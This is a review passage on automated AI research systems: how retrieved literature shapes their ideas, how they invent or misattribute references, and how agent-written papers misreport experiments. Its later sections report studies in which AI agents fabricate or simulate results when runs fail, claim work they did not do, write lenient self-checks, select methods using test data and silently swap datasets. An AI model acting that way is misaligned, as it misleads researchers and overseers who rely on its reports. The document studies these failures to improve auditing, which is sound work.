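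CAR's ideas were more feasible than the Research Ideation Agent's with both models, and as original or nearly as original. Its ideas were also less feasible than those of either version of the AI Scientist. Small differences deserve little weight, because the judges' feasibility scores correlated only weakly with those of human experts (0.33 to 0.38) on an earlier set of proposals, and the experts hardly agreed with one another.

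### Running the ideas

Yu and colleagues tested whether CAR's proposals worked by giving them to the part of the template-free AI Scientist that writes and runs experiments. They compared the results with those the AI Scientist got from its own ideas. Eight tasks involved improving existing machine-learning code, and ten involved writing biomedical prediction programs without any starting code. They excluded one biomedical task from the totals because its data contained the answers.

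On the machine-learning tasks, CAR won 75% of its task-by-task comparisons with the other AI systems, and the AI Scientist won 56%. On the biomedical tasks, where the comparisons included a human entry, the human entry won 72%, CAR 65% and the AI Scientist 54%. CAR and the AI Scientist were much closer in average score, with 0.167 and 0.160 on the machine-learning tasks and 0.810 and 0.806 on the biomedical tasks.

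Between the two systems that shared the experiment program, CAR's ideas did better on 11 tasks and worse on 5, with one tie. If the two sets of ideas were equally good, a split at least this uneven would still occur about one time in five. The biomedical benchmark's organisers have since rebuilt six of the tasks. Because the template-free AI Scientist also searches the literature, the trials compare two ways of using papers and can't show how either system would do without them.

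A run can score well without using the idea it was meant to test. For a task on recognising unfamiliar images, CAR proposed a change to how the model trains. The standard training procedure was in a file that the experiment program could not edit, and Yu and colleagues found no trace of the proposed change in 100 saved versions of the code. The run still beat the baseline on validation data by other means. CAR could not have learned from the papers behind the proposal which files the program could edit.

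To test which parts of CAR matter, Yu and colleagues compared the full system with nine altered versions. Some wrote the proposal in one step, one replaced the four operations with free-form reasoning, one scrambled the names of the relations in the graph, one switched off the checks, and four each lacked one operation. The main measure was methodological novelty, which judges scored on a ten-point scale by comparing each proposal with ten retrieved papers. With both GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the full system scored about 0.4 points higher than the simplest one-step version. It scored 0.37 points higher than free-form reasoning with GLM-5.2, but 0.02 points lower with GPT-5.4.

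After Yu and colleagues corrected for making nine comparisons, none of the differences in methodological novelty was statistically significant. The operations make an idea's development visible, but there is no good evidence that they make the ideas more novel. All nine altered versions kept the same 20 papers and the entities extracted from them, so the ablations did not test whether the literature itself helped.

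### Taking the papers away

In *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs*, Wang, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of removing the literature. They had ten open models write 45,000 ideas on 15 machine-learning topics. Each model received either the topic alone or the topic with the titles and abstracts of eight papers, under an otherwise identical procedure. They chose the papers in five ways, including by similarity to the topic, number of citations, and chains of references. All the papers dated from 2026, and the main comparison used four models from 2025, which were unlikely to have seen them in training.

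An LLM judge rated ideas built from retrieved papers as slightly less feasible than ideas built without them. Average feasibility was 6.06 out of 10 without papers and between 5.47 and 5.84 with them, depending on how Wang and colleagues chose the papers. Significance ratings rose from 7.05 to between 7.13 and 7.29. The pattern was much the same for three newer commercial models, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5, with feasibility lower with papers in 14 of the 15 comparisons. The effect varied by subject. In reinforcement learning, feasibility fell by about a point with every way of choosing papers, while in applications to science and cognition one way raised it by a point.

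The drop may have occurred because abstracts describe ambitious methods but leave out the code, data and computing they required. A model that combines several such methods may easily propose more than anyone can build, as Jansen and colleagues saw before they added codeblocks. Wang and colleagues tested only titles and abstracts, so their result doesn't apply to systems that read whole papers and reuse working code. Nobody implemented the ideas, and the judge's quality scores correlated only weakly with human ratings (0.31) on a sample of 20.

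The effect of papers also depends on the model. Wang and colleagues compared 2025 models with 2026 models from the same four families, using an overall score that averages feasibility, validity, significance and clarity. Papers lowered this score by 0.17 points for the older models and raised it by 0.08 for the newer ones, mostly because the newer models scored lower than the older ones without papers.

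### Building on the agents' own papers

Agents can also read papers written by other agents. Schmidgall and Moor (2025) built a shared archive for such papers, *AgentRxiv*, and tested it with models that are now old. They told an automated laboratory to find better ways of prompting GPT-4o mini on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The laboratory wrote 40 papers in sequence, reading five of its own earlier papers and five from the preprint server arXiv before each one. Accuracy rose from 70.2% to 78.2% with the best method. When they repeated the procedure without the laboratory's earlier papers, accuracy levelled off between 73.4% and 73.8% after about ten papers.

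The difference is probably real, since three more runs with the archive averaged 77.4%. But both versions could search arXiv, so the comparison tests the value of an agent's own records, not of scientific literature in general. Those records are unusually useful because they cover the same task, model and metric, and describe what the laboratory has already tried. Ordinary papers rarely match a new experiment so closely.

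Part of the gain may be specific to this test, because every method was scored on the same 500 problems and later papers built on whatever had scored well. The best method also raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy on other question sets, from 63.1% to 70.8% on one and from 74.9% to 81.6% on another. On MATH-500, however, average accuracy across five models rose by only one point, from 82.3% to 83.3%. Schmidgall and Moor describe the better discoveries as mostly variations on existing algorithms.

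An archive like this can also spread mistakes. Some of the laboratory's papers reported results that its code had not produced, and Schmidgall and Moor had to check the code and output by hand before they accepted an accuracy figure. In other cases, the plan was to adjust the randomness of a model's answers, but the model's provider had disabled that setting. The agent removed the setting to get the code to run, then wrote the paper as if the method had worked as planned. A later agent that read such a paper would have learned something false about an untested method.

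### A narrower range of ideas

Papers also influence how varied a system's ideas are. Wang and colleagues measured variety as the average distance between numerical encodings of the ideas. Ideas that a model wrote from the same eight papers were 5.6% to 17.9% less varied than ideas written without papers. Ideas pooled from ten different sets of papers were 10.2% to 18.1% more varied than ideas written without papers for four of the five ways of choosing the papers. The exception was following chains of references, which produced similar sets of papers.

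To find out which papers mattered, they removed one at a time and measured how much the model's predictions for the same idea changed. For a given part of an idea, the influence of paper $k$ is

$$A_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathrm{JS}\left(\pi_j,\, \pi_j^{-k}\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens in that part, $\pi_j$ is the model's probability distribution for token $j$ with all eight papers present, and $\pi_j^{-k}$ is the distribution without paper $k$. JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero when the two distributions are identical and increases the more they differ.

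Wang and colleagues divided each idea into its motivation, core idea, approach and validation plan, and identified the paper that most influenced each part. In 79.3% of ideas, only one or two papers had the most influence across all four parts, and in 39.5% a single paper did. So a system that retrieves eight papers may in practice build on only one. The order of the papers can also affect what a system proposes. Even after shuffling, the first paper received 22% to 35% of the total influence (an equal share would be 12.5%).

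Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, found a similar concentration in complete ideation systems. They generated 219,655 ideas with five agent frameworks and five language models. The ideas were less varied than human papers in the same research area and stayed much closer to the starting literature than later human work did. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* reports that models also tend to propose ideas that connect the supplied papers, even when the prompt is worded more neutrally.

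Generating more ideas from the same papers adds little variety, whereas changing the papers usually helps. CodeScientist drew a new random pair of papers for each prompt, but most of its ideas were still close variations of one another, often of the form "apply this method to that benchmark". The benefit of changing papers may also be shrinking. Wang and colleagues compared models from 2025 and 2026 and found that ideas written without papers became more varied, while the variety of ideas written with papers hardly changed. For the newer models, even ideas pooled from different sets of papers were slightly less varied on average than ideas written from the topic alone.

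## Errors in references and in claims about the literature

An automated-research system also depends on the literature when it writes its paper, because it has to cite earlier work and describe its results. The system can cite a paper that doesn't exist, get the author, year or other details of a real paper wrong, cite a real paper for a claim the paper doesn't support, or leave out a paper that matters.

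Retrieval can nearly eliminate invented references if the system may cite only papers that its search returned. It can also prevent errors in the details of a reference, but only if a program copies the reference from the index, because a language model that retypes it can still change it. How well retrieval prevents omissions depends on the quality of the search. Retrieval helps least with unsupported claims, because even when the search finds the right paper, the model still writes the sentence about it, and a person or program has to check that sentence against the paper.

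### Invented references

The clearest comparison of models with and without retrieval comes from a February 2026 paper in *Nature* by Asai, Hajishirzi and colleagues on OpenScholar, a system that writes literature reviews. According to Ai2's *Now in Nature* (2026), OpenScholar finds relevant passages in 45 million open-access papers and writes an answer that cites them. It then assesses and revises its draft. GPT-4o invented about 78–90% of its citations, according to the journal's press release, Nature Asia's *Computer science* (2026), which describes OpenScholar's citation accuracy as similar to that of human experts. Asai and colleagues found no invented references in OpenScholar's reviews in computer science and biomedicine, according to Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’* (2026).

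GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its rate is out of date, but the size of the difference still shows how much a model improves when it doesn't have to cite from memory. OpenScholar's lead in answer correctness was much smaller, at 6.1%. GPT-4o could evidently state many of the facts correctly without being able to identify their sources. When it and similar models did cite real papers, the abstracts mostly didn't support the claims.

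Merely requiring references can increase the number of invalid ones. Davis and Mahmoud (2026), in *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, had four systems write 36 academic-style documents. Stricter citation requirements were associated with more invalid references, while prompts without them more often led to unsupported claims. The test was small, but the pattern is plausible, since a model that must supply a reference and has none can only omit it or make one up.

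Invented references also get into papers that people write with AI. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the largest of several audits, looked up the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. Some references had no match even before language models were widely used, because of formatting errors and gaps in the indexes, so the audit counted only the excess over that earlier rate. By August 2025 the excess had reached 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv (biology preprints), 1.91% on SSRN (mainly social science) and 0.27% in a sample of journal articles. Extrapolating to the end of the year gives about 147,000 invented references for 2025. About 79% of the invented references in arXiv submissions got past its moderators.

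These figures are for people who use AI, not for automated-research systems. People find many of their references without a model and remove some of the invented ones. In experiments from 2023 to 2025, language models that were asked directly for references invented between 20% and 91% of them.

The audits' estimates of how common the problem is also differ. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) covers a study led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University, which found a rate of one paper in 2,828 for 2023, one in 458 for 2025 and one in 277 for 2026. In the journal articles that Zhao, Wang and colleagues sampled, the share with at least one unmatched reference rose by about two percentage points, several times Topaz's rate for 2025. Topaz's group used AI to separate invented references from formatting differences and may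 have excluded too many, while the rise that Zhao, Wang and colleagues found may include other errors that became more common. A hand-checked study of computing education, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), found 3 invented references in one conference's 2025 proceedings and 17 in its 2026 proceedings. None of these audits covers papers published after the spring of 2026, so the rate may have changed since.

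### Wrong details and missed papers

Wrong details in references are harder to eliminate than invented papers, even when models can search the web. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash by giving them the titles and author names for 931 papers and asking for complete reference entries. The models filled in 83.6% of the fields correctly, but only 50.9% of the entries were correct in every field. If errors in different fields were independent, only about 23% of entries would have been fully correct, so errors tend to occur together, as when a model substitutes one paper's record for another's.

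Accuracy was 27.7 points lower for recent papers than for famous ones. Rao and Callison-Burch conclude that the models relied heavily on memory even when they could search, though search engines may also have been slow to index the newest papers.

Rao and Callison-Burch then added a second step, in which the model revised each entry against a record that a program had fetched from publishers' data. The share of fully correct entries rose to 78.3%. The revision rarely introduced new errors (0.8%, compared with 4.8% when the model searched and revised in a single step). The improvement may look larger than it is, because the same program had collected many of the records used as correct answers, although they checked those records against other databases.

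*AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I* (Hell, Vovk and colleagues, July 2026) measured invented references, wrong details and missed papers together. The study used eight research projects, each designed by an expert who also searched the literature for it. Students without experience of the projects gave the same background to three models from mid-2025, all of which could search online. The experts judged whether the models' suggestions were relevant, and the team checked the details of every reference the experts had not found themselves.

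| | ChatGPT-4o | ChatGPT Deep Research | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| References checked | 196 | 139 | 306 |
| Correct in every detail | 46 (23%) | 108 (78%) | 57 (19%) |
| Real paper, wrong details | 149 (76%) | 31 (22%) | 228 (75%) |
| Invented | 1 (0.5%) | 0 | 21 (7%) |
| Missed, of the experts' 194 papers | 177 (91%) | 176 (91%) | 183 (94%) |
| Irrelevant, of all suggestions | 84 of 219 (38%) | 20 of 157 (13%) | 157 of 325 (48%) |

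ChatGPT Deep Research, which searches in many steps before it answers, was clearly the most reliable. The most common mistake across the three models was a wrong first author. These models are old. When Hell and colleagues repeated one project with ChatGPT Pro 5.5, all 40 references they checked were perfect. That is a great improvement, but a sample of 40 is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 7%.

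Better tools had corrected the details, but the newer model found no more of the expert's papers than ChatGPT-4o had. Each listed 4 of the 14 that the expert had chosen for that project.

The miss rates in the table are probably too high, though. If a model and an expert both listed a paper but put it in different categories, such as "recent" and "highly cited", the study counted it as missed. The experts also left out some relevant papers, and each model suggested more than 100 that the experts had not listed but considered relevant. Hell and colleagues observed that the models kept close to a project's keywords, while the experts also chose foundational papers and work from neighbouring fields. An automated-research system that searches by keyword would tend to miss the same kinds of paper, and a reviewer cannot detect a missing paper by checking the references that are listed.

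### A repair to the reference file

Jr. AI Scientist, which extends a single published paper, starts with that paper's reference list and adds entries from Semantic Scholar. This should have kept invented references out, but Miyai and colleagues found that when the writing agent revised a draft in response to feedback, it sometimes edited the reference file, giving papers the wrong authors or adding papers that don't exist.

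Retrieving references at the start had not been enough to prevent errors, because the agent could still write to the reference file afterwards. Miyai and colleagues therefore changed the system to fetch every new or revised entry from Semantic Scholar during revision. The agent had also sometimes created a second reference file and cited from that, so they instructed it to use only the verified one. None of the three papers they released cites a non-existent work.

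After the repair, the agent still cited real papers in the wrong places. For papers outside the original reference list, it worked from summaries of their abstracts, which often had too little detail to show what a paper could support. It cited the papers on the original list correctly, probably because it could read how the original paper had used them. Miyai and colleagues think that reliable citation would require understanding the cited papers much more deeply.

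### How an invented claim acquires a citation

Many systems divide the reading and writing among several agents, and a claim can depart from its source at each handover. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traces such errors in three open-source "deep research" systems, which search the web and write long reports with citations. These systems don't run experiments, but they handle sources much as the literature stages of an automated-research system do. A searcher summarises web pages, a researcher turns the summaries into notes, and an orchestrator assembles the report. One system also has a reporter, which drafts the chapters.

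To test an agent, Hirsch and colleagues compared its sentences with the material it had received, not with the original web pages. If the material didn't support a sentence, they counted it as a hallucination. If it did, they checked whether the agent had relied on uncited material, dropped the citation or kept only some of the citations needed. To trace a faulty sentence in the final report, they started with the agent that wrote it and worked back through the agents that had supplied the material until they found the one that introduced the error.

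They applied this to reports on 20 questions, sampling up to 10 sentences per agent for each.

| | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty sentences: searcher's summaries | 62.0% | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Faulty sentences: researcher | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Faulty sentences: reporter | none used | 61.6% | none used |
| Faulty sentences: orchestrator | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |
| Final-report errors that began with the orchestrator | 84.7% | 52.6% | 100% |
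| Claims in the final report that their citations support | 58.7% | 28.5% | 7.1% |

A language model, GPT-5 mini, made these judgements and agreed with human annotators on 76% of a sample of 50 sentences, so the rates are approximate. The differences between agents are often too large for this imprecision to explain. AI-Q's searcher combined several pages in each summary, while the other two summarised one page at a time and made far fewer errors. When AI-Q's searcher copied passages from single pages, only 3.8% of them were faulty. Merging sources therefore seems prone to error, although the systems also used different language models.

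These faults include missing and unusable citations as well as false statements. About 31% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports were hallucinations, and most of the rest were missing or incomplete citations. Some of MS-Agent's citations pointed to its own internal notes, which a reader can't open. TrajectoryKit, which ran on a small model throughout, had the most serious problem. Hallucinations made up 95% of its errors, and its orchestrator repeatedly attributed precise but invented statistics to sources.

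In one report by AI-Q, a false claim began with the searcher. While summarising pages about a new US Space Force office for operations between the Earth and the Moon, it added that tracking data would go into joint databases for military and civilian users. This wasn't in any of the pages. The researcher repeated the claim in its notes and attached the addresses of the pages. The orchestrator then wrote that there were plans to put tracking data into shared databases, and cited real articles about the office. The researcher and the orchestrator had both reported their material accurately, so checking either one alone would have found no error. The links in the final report worked, and a reader would have had to open the articles to discover that the claim wasn't there.

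In another report, the researcher made up a procedure for scheduling computing capacity, including commands, and cited official documentation that did not contain it. The orchestrator reduced this to a vague sentence with the same citation, which made the fabrication harder to recognise.

Hirsch and colleagues tried two changes to AI-Q on 50 questions. One gave the orchestrator passages copied from the web pages instead of the researcher's notes, and the other told it not to use information without a citation. Each raised the share of claims supported by their citations from about 65% to about 70%, but the standard errors were three to four points, so the gain could be due to chance. The copied passages also raised citation precision, which measures whether citations are relevant to their claims, from 87.6% to 94.1%. Giving the orchestrator the original wording is promising, but about 30%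 of claims still lacked adequate support.

### Real references for false claims

A claim can be false even when its reference exists, has the right details and supports the sentence, because the source may be wrong or the argument built on it may be bad. *PseudoBench* (2026) tested an extreme case. It gave seven agent systems 200 pseudoscientific claims, each with supposed evidence, and told them to carry out a research project in support of each claim and write it up as a paper. One task concerned a perpetual motion machine. The claims came from Wikipedia's material on pseudoscience and from a Chinese online forum, and the selection excluded genuine scientific controversies.

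The systems usually complied, and none refused outright more than 4% of the time. Of the reports each system wrote, at most 13.4% rejected or substantially corrected the claim. A report took between three and a half and fourteen minutes on average. The systems accepted claims in physics, engineering and earth science more often than claims about mysticism or mathematics. This may be because they could support the former with familiar formulas and models, whereas a mathematical claim can be checked by calculation.

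The benchmark also gives each system a resistance score, and the best was only 27.4%. This score is hard to interpret because it falls when a report is well organised and well written, so a report would lose points for these qualities even if it refuted the claims. The rates at which systems rejected the claims are easier to understand.

The instructions were also partly responsible, since they asked for support. With a neutral prompt, Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, rejected or corrected the claim in 48.5% of its reports, up from 7% with the original instructions, but it kept the claim at least in part in the rest. A system that chooses its own question may never be told to defend nonsense, but it can retrieve a bad paper and treat its conclusion as a premise, which is close to what happened under the neutral prompt.

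GPT-5.4 flagged between 3.9% (Codex) and 18.0% (EvoScientist) of the references to outside work as possibly invented. The rest were not flagged, even though they appeared in reports arguing for claims with no scientific basis. Many other citations, including 78.2% of all those in EvoScientist's reports, pointed to files the systems had produced themselves. Claude Code cited the most, at about ten references per report, and its reports also scored highest overall for academic polish, adherence to the false claim and power to mislead.

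## Errors in experiments and reported results

Experimental results are harder to check than references because a reader needs the code, logs and saved output, and most readers see only the finished paper. Researchers who have examined all of these materials often find that the paper does not match what the AI system did.

### Papers that don't match the work

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim et al., 2026) tested nine agents on the same 15 open research problems, in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. Ten scientists, most with ties to US national laboratories, proposed the problems as unpublished follow-ups to their own papers and set conditions a good follow-up had to meet. For each problem, the agents received the original paper, its code and data, the proposed direction and all the conditions. They could search the web and had no time limit. Each had to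 submit a paper with its code and logs.

An LLM judge, GPT-6 Astra, then checked the integrity of each submission against about 18 criteria. Reported numbers had to trace to recorded output, the described method had to match the code, and the agent had to have run the experiments it claimed. The check also ruled out tuning on test data, misreporting the baseline and hard-coding results (typing in values that the program should compute). A submission had to meet every criterion. The judge graded each submission four times, and a criterion counted as met only if the judge found it met in at least three gradings.

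Only 21 of the 135 submissions (16%) passed the integrity check. GPT-6 Astra wrote 11 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol six and Claude Opus 5.5 four. None of the 90 submissions from the other six agents passed. Only one of the 21 also included all the required material, and no submission met the scientists' standard for a successful follow-up. Among the 114 that failed, the judge found a mismatch between paper and code in 90, numbers that contradicted the evidence in 85, and claims of work that the agent had not done in 68. Only two contained hard-coded results.

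A submission fails if it has a single fault, and some of the faults are small. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) went through the judge's records and found cases such as a paper that claims ten repeats when the agent ran nine, or 400 passes through the training data when the logs record 320. But near misses don't explain most of the failures. If submissions could pass by meeting 90% of the criteria, which allows roughly one fault each, 31 would pass, all from the same three agents.

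Many errors survived because the agents checked their own work badly. Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 submissions and found overly lenient self-checks in 58. In one case, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four variants of a method at two settings, but its launch program included them at only one. The model then wrote a second program to check for missing runs, using the launch program's list instead of the original plan, so the check reported that all 41 runs were complete although four planned experiments had never started.

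### Real numbers in the wrong place

Fabrication means reporting a result that never existed. Misattribution means reporting a real number as if it came from a different experiment, metric or run. The two have different remedies. Software that inserts each number directly from the right result file would prevent much misattribution, but fabrication often begins because there is no result to insert.

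Alfaqeeh and colleagues compared 256 numerical claims from 18 of the submissions with the agents' files. Of these, 45 were settings or extraction errors, not results. Of the other 211, 158 could be traced to the right result, 47 appeared in the files only as something else, and 6 did not appear at all. The sample deliberately included many claims that an automatic checker had approved. After correcting for this, they estimated that 81% of unsupported numbers existed elsewhere in the agents' files.

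One paper reported the baseline's score of 0.9992 as the score of its new method. Another reported an error of 0.045 that was a standard deviation from a different run. Two of the researchers labelled the claims without seeing the checker's verdicts. They agreed on 94% of the 48 claims that both labelled, after one of them had revised four labels to fit the written rules.

Still, the 81% probably overstates misattribution. The files contain so many numbers that a false one often matches something by chance. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues altered reported numbers slightly to make them wrong, about 88% still matched a value in the files, so an invented number would usually be counted among the 47 matched numbers rather than the 6 missing ones. One of the 47, a multiplier of 1.57, matched a log line recording that a step took 1.57 seconds, which is weak evidence that the agent copied it from there.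 The evidence is stronger when the matching value belongs to a closely related result. The six missing numbers may not be fabricated either, because an agent can compute a value without saving it or take one from an earlier paper.

### Tracing a number to its source

Searching the files for a reported number is a poor test because it accepted between 87% and 95% of the unsupported claims. Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore built a checker that tests provenance, the link between a reported number and the run it came from. It uses no language model, so it always gives the same verdict on the same files.

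The checker extracts each number from the paper along with the surrounding text or, in a table, the row label, column header and caption. It then looks in the result files and logs for values that round to the same number. It ignores the agent's own prose and code, as well as bulk data. For each match, it measures how well the words around the number fit the stored value's label and file path:

$$s = \frac{|C \cap E|}{\sqrt{|C \cup E|}\,\sqrt{|C|}}$$

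Here $C$ is the set of content words around the number in the paper, and $E$ is the set of words attached to the stored value. If $C$ has nine words, $E$ has four, and they share two, the score is $2/(\sqrt{11} \times \sqrt{9})$, or about 0.20, which is above the checker's minimum of 0.12.

A good score can also arise by chance, so the checker repeats the search with ten decoys, which are false numbers close to the real one. For 0.4583, the decoys range from 0.4573 to 0.4593. The checker certifies the claim only if the real number scores higher than every decoy.

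One paper reported an entropy of 0.8749 bits. The best match was 0.87487, stored under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits", and the checker certified the result with a score of 0.38. Another paper reported a result of 0.1000, which appeared 24 times in the files. The best match was a configuration setting with a score of 0.11, so the checker did not certify the result.

The checker certified 85 of the 211 results, and the annotators had labelled 78 of those 85 (92%) as traceable. In papers that were not used to develop the checker, 27 of the 29 certified results were traceable. Its drawback is low coverage, as it certifies only about 23% of the results in a typical paper. Most uncertified results are not errors, and in the same new papers, 19 of the 31 were traceable.

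The language model Claude Opus 5.5, given the same evidence as the annotators, recognised 95% of the traceable results but also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, while the checker accepted 7. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest letting the checker certify the results it can and using a model to sort the rest for human review.

They also ran the checker on 99 of the 135 submissions. On average, it certified 76% of the numbers in papers by GPT-6 Astra and 63% in those by GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 8% to 17% for each of the other seven agents. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 14%, although the official judge had rated its integrity almost as high as GPT-5.6 Sol's. The judge applied only two or three number-tracing criteria to each submission, so it may have checked mainly headline results. The comparison is rough because it excludes the submissions with the largest files and covers only four papers by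 GPT-6 Astra.

### A more lenient judge

GPT-6 Astra judged all the submissions, including its own, which did best. Alfaqeeh and colleagues regraded 30 submissions with Claude Opus 5.5, using the same criteria but different software to run the judge. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 12 of them, while GPT-6 Astra had passed 6. Seven submissions passed only with Claude Opus 5.5 and one only with GPT-6 Astra.

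Both judges found the fewest faults in submissions by OpenAI's agents, followed by Anthropic's and then the open-weight models. This makes it less likely that GPT-6 Astra ranked OpenAI's agents first because of bias. Claude was most lenient towards Anthropic's agents, but the difference could be chance. Nobody resolved the disagreements by hand, so it is unclear which judge was more accurate.

Lee and colleagues compared their judge with the scientists who had proposed the research. The two agreed on all 41 points about whether a paper had achieved its goal. But the scientists assessed the papers' scientific merit and did not audit the code or logs, so their agreement does little to validate the judge's integrity verdicts.

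### Made-up results and impossible tasks

Earlier agents often made the more basic error of reporting results without real data. For *MLR-Bench*, Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2025) collected 201 research tasks from machine-learning workshops and used ten to test whether agents could carry out experiments. According to an LLM judge that could read the code and logs, Claude Code, a coding agent then running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, based its results on made-up or placeholder data in eight of the ten. Later papers often cite this as a rate of 80%, but with only ten tasks the true rate could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%.

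The logs show that when an experiment crashed or lacked the software it needed, the agent sometimes generated simulated results instead of reporting the failure, even when its instructions forbade making up results. Human reviewers noticed some implausible numbers, such as a score of 0.65 for random guessing, which should have scored about 0.5. The judge found more cases because it had access to the code.

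Chen and colleagues also examined ten papers from their own agent and ten from the template-free AI Scientist. More than half of each system's papers contained faked results. People confirmed the faults that LLM judges had flagged but did not look for more, so the count may be too low. Beel and colleagues had earlier found wrong or invented numbers in four of seven manuscripts from the first AI Scientist.

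Agents could avoid this fault by admitting when they cannot do the work. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026) tested whether they do so, using 33 tasks that an agent could not complete honestly, such as analysing a data file that has column names but no data. The agent could finish the task or quit with an explanation, and quitting was the right choice. Seven models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, attempted every task.

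Human annotators used a checklist for each task and found misconduct in 36 of the 231 runs (16%). Another 43 runs were methodologically poor but not dishonest, bringing the total to 79 (34%). Claude had one case of misconduct in 33 tasks, and Kimi 2.5 Pro had 12.

When data were missing, all seven models made up data, and they differed mainly in whether they disclosed it. In one run, Claude received an empty table of sensor readings, reported that it had loaded 2,400 rows, and wrote a maintenance schedule for four machines that did not exist. Removing pressure to finish from the prompt reduced undisclosed fabrication from 20.6% to 3.2%, but the models still made up data about as often.

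These rates come from tasks designed to tempt the agent to make up data, so they don't show how often it would do so in ordinary research. But they show that a system needs a way to stop without writing a paper when there is nothing to report.

### Choosing datasets, metrics and results

No model in the tests by Yang and colleagues misused test data or picked a flattering metric. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) had studied the same faults in two complete systems, the template-free AI Scientist and Agent Laboratory, both of which plan, run and write up machine-learning experiments. They invented a task, deciding whether a sequence of coloured shapes obeys a hidden rule. No model could have seen it in training, and they could control its difficulty and know the best possible score.

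In a test of benchmark choice, each system had to choose four of 20 datasets, which varied in difficulty and were listed under random names in random order. Agent Laboratory chose the first four on the list in 82% of 945 runs. When The AI Scientist was given only the names, it chose evenly across difficulty levels. When it was also given the best known score on each dataset, the share of its choices from the easiest group rose from 18% to 47%.

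One test for data leakage used datasets in which some examples had wrong labels, which limited the accuracy expected without leakage to 80% or 70%. A much higher score would suggest that the system had used the test answers during training. Neither the AI Scientist nor Agent Laboratory did this in 20 runs each, but the AI Scientist replaced the dataset or used only part of it in five runs. It reported 100% accuracy in three of these and 97% in another. Agent Laboratory made similar changes in two runs. The resulting papers did not always disclose the change, so a reader could mistake a perfect score on an easier problem for a result on the original one.

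The test for metric misuse supplied two equally valid metrics and test data with errors that lowered one metric more than the other. Neither Agent Laboratory nor The AI Scientist consistently chose the metric that made its results look better, but their choices were still arbitrary. Agent Laboratory reported only one metric in all 20 runs when that metric was listed first, but reported both in 17 of 20 runs when the other was listed first. The AI Scientist used neither metric in 16 of 40 runs and reported measures of its own choice instead.

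The most serious problem was that systems chose between methods after seeing their test results. A system should choose by results on validation data and use the test data only once, at the end. Luo and colleagues gave each system's selection step five candidate experiments, then swapped the test scores so that the candidate with the best training and validation results had the worst test score. A system that ignored test scores would have made the same choices after the swap. But the AI Scientist chose the best candidate 31.5% of the time, down from 82%, and the worst 49% of the time, up from 0%. Agent Laboratory changed in the same direction but less, choosing the worst candidate 10% of the time, up from 1%.

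The systems use the test data to make the choice, so they have no unused data for a final test. The reported score is likely to be too high, even if the paper reports every number accurately.

### What the logs and code reveal

A paper alone contains little evidence of these faults. Luo and colleagues asked a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to look for each of the four faults in a set of 200 projects, half of which had the fault. Given only the paper, the model was right 51% of the time, about as good as guessing. Given the logs and code as well, it was right 74% of the time. Accuracy rose most for data leakage, from 45.5% to 80%, and least for the choice of benchmark, from 57.5% to 72.5%.

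The researchers planted some of the faults, including the data leakage, and edited the logs to match. Faults that arise naturally may be harder to find. The model also wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects. If 100 of 1,000 papers had a fault, the model would correctly flag about 78 and wrongly flag 270. With that many false alarms, access to logs helps an auditor decide which papers to examine but isn't enough to justify rejecting one.

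### Why interpretation fares worst

A system can run the right analysis, report it accurately and still draw the wrong conclusion. *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu et al., 2025) measured such errors of interpretation separately. The system it describes, also called Kosmos, takes a dataset and a research goal, then alternates between data analysis and literature search for up to 12 hours. It reads about 1,500 papers per run and links each statement in its report to a paper or code.

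Scientists with relevant expertise marked each of 102 statements from three Kosmos reports as supported or refuted. They ran their own analyses or literature searches, without seeing the code or papers that Kosmos had cited. This is a stricter test than checking the cited code and papers, because a scientist who reruns faulty code will get the same faulty answer.

The scientists supported 79.4% of the statements overall. They supported 85.5% of those from data analysis (47 of 55), 82.1% of those from literature (23 of 28) and 57.9% of interpretations that combined the two (11 of 19). Because there were only 19 interpretations, their true rate could be anywhere from about 34% to 80%, so the gap between them and the other statements is probably real but its size is uncertain.

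Part of the gap may come from errors in the statements an interpretation builds on. If an interpretation needs one correct analysis and one correct reading of the literature, and these fail independently, both will be correct only about 70% of the time ($0.855 \times 0.821$), so even perfect reasoning would often start from a false premise. Mitchener and colleagues attribute the gap to the system's tendency to confuse statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones, and their evaluators found that it often made claims that were too strong.

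Interpretations can also go beyond what the data can show. In a study of cooled mouse brains, Kosmos concluded that cells were recycling the building blocks of DNA and RNA rather than making new ones. This matched the original researchers' explanation, but the data included only the amount of each substance at one moment, and ruling out new production would have required measurements over time. Unlike some coding errors, an unsupported conclusion doesn't cause a crash or an error message.

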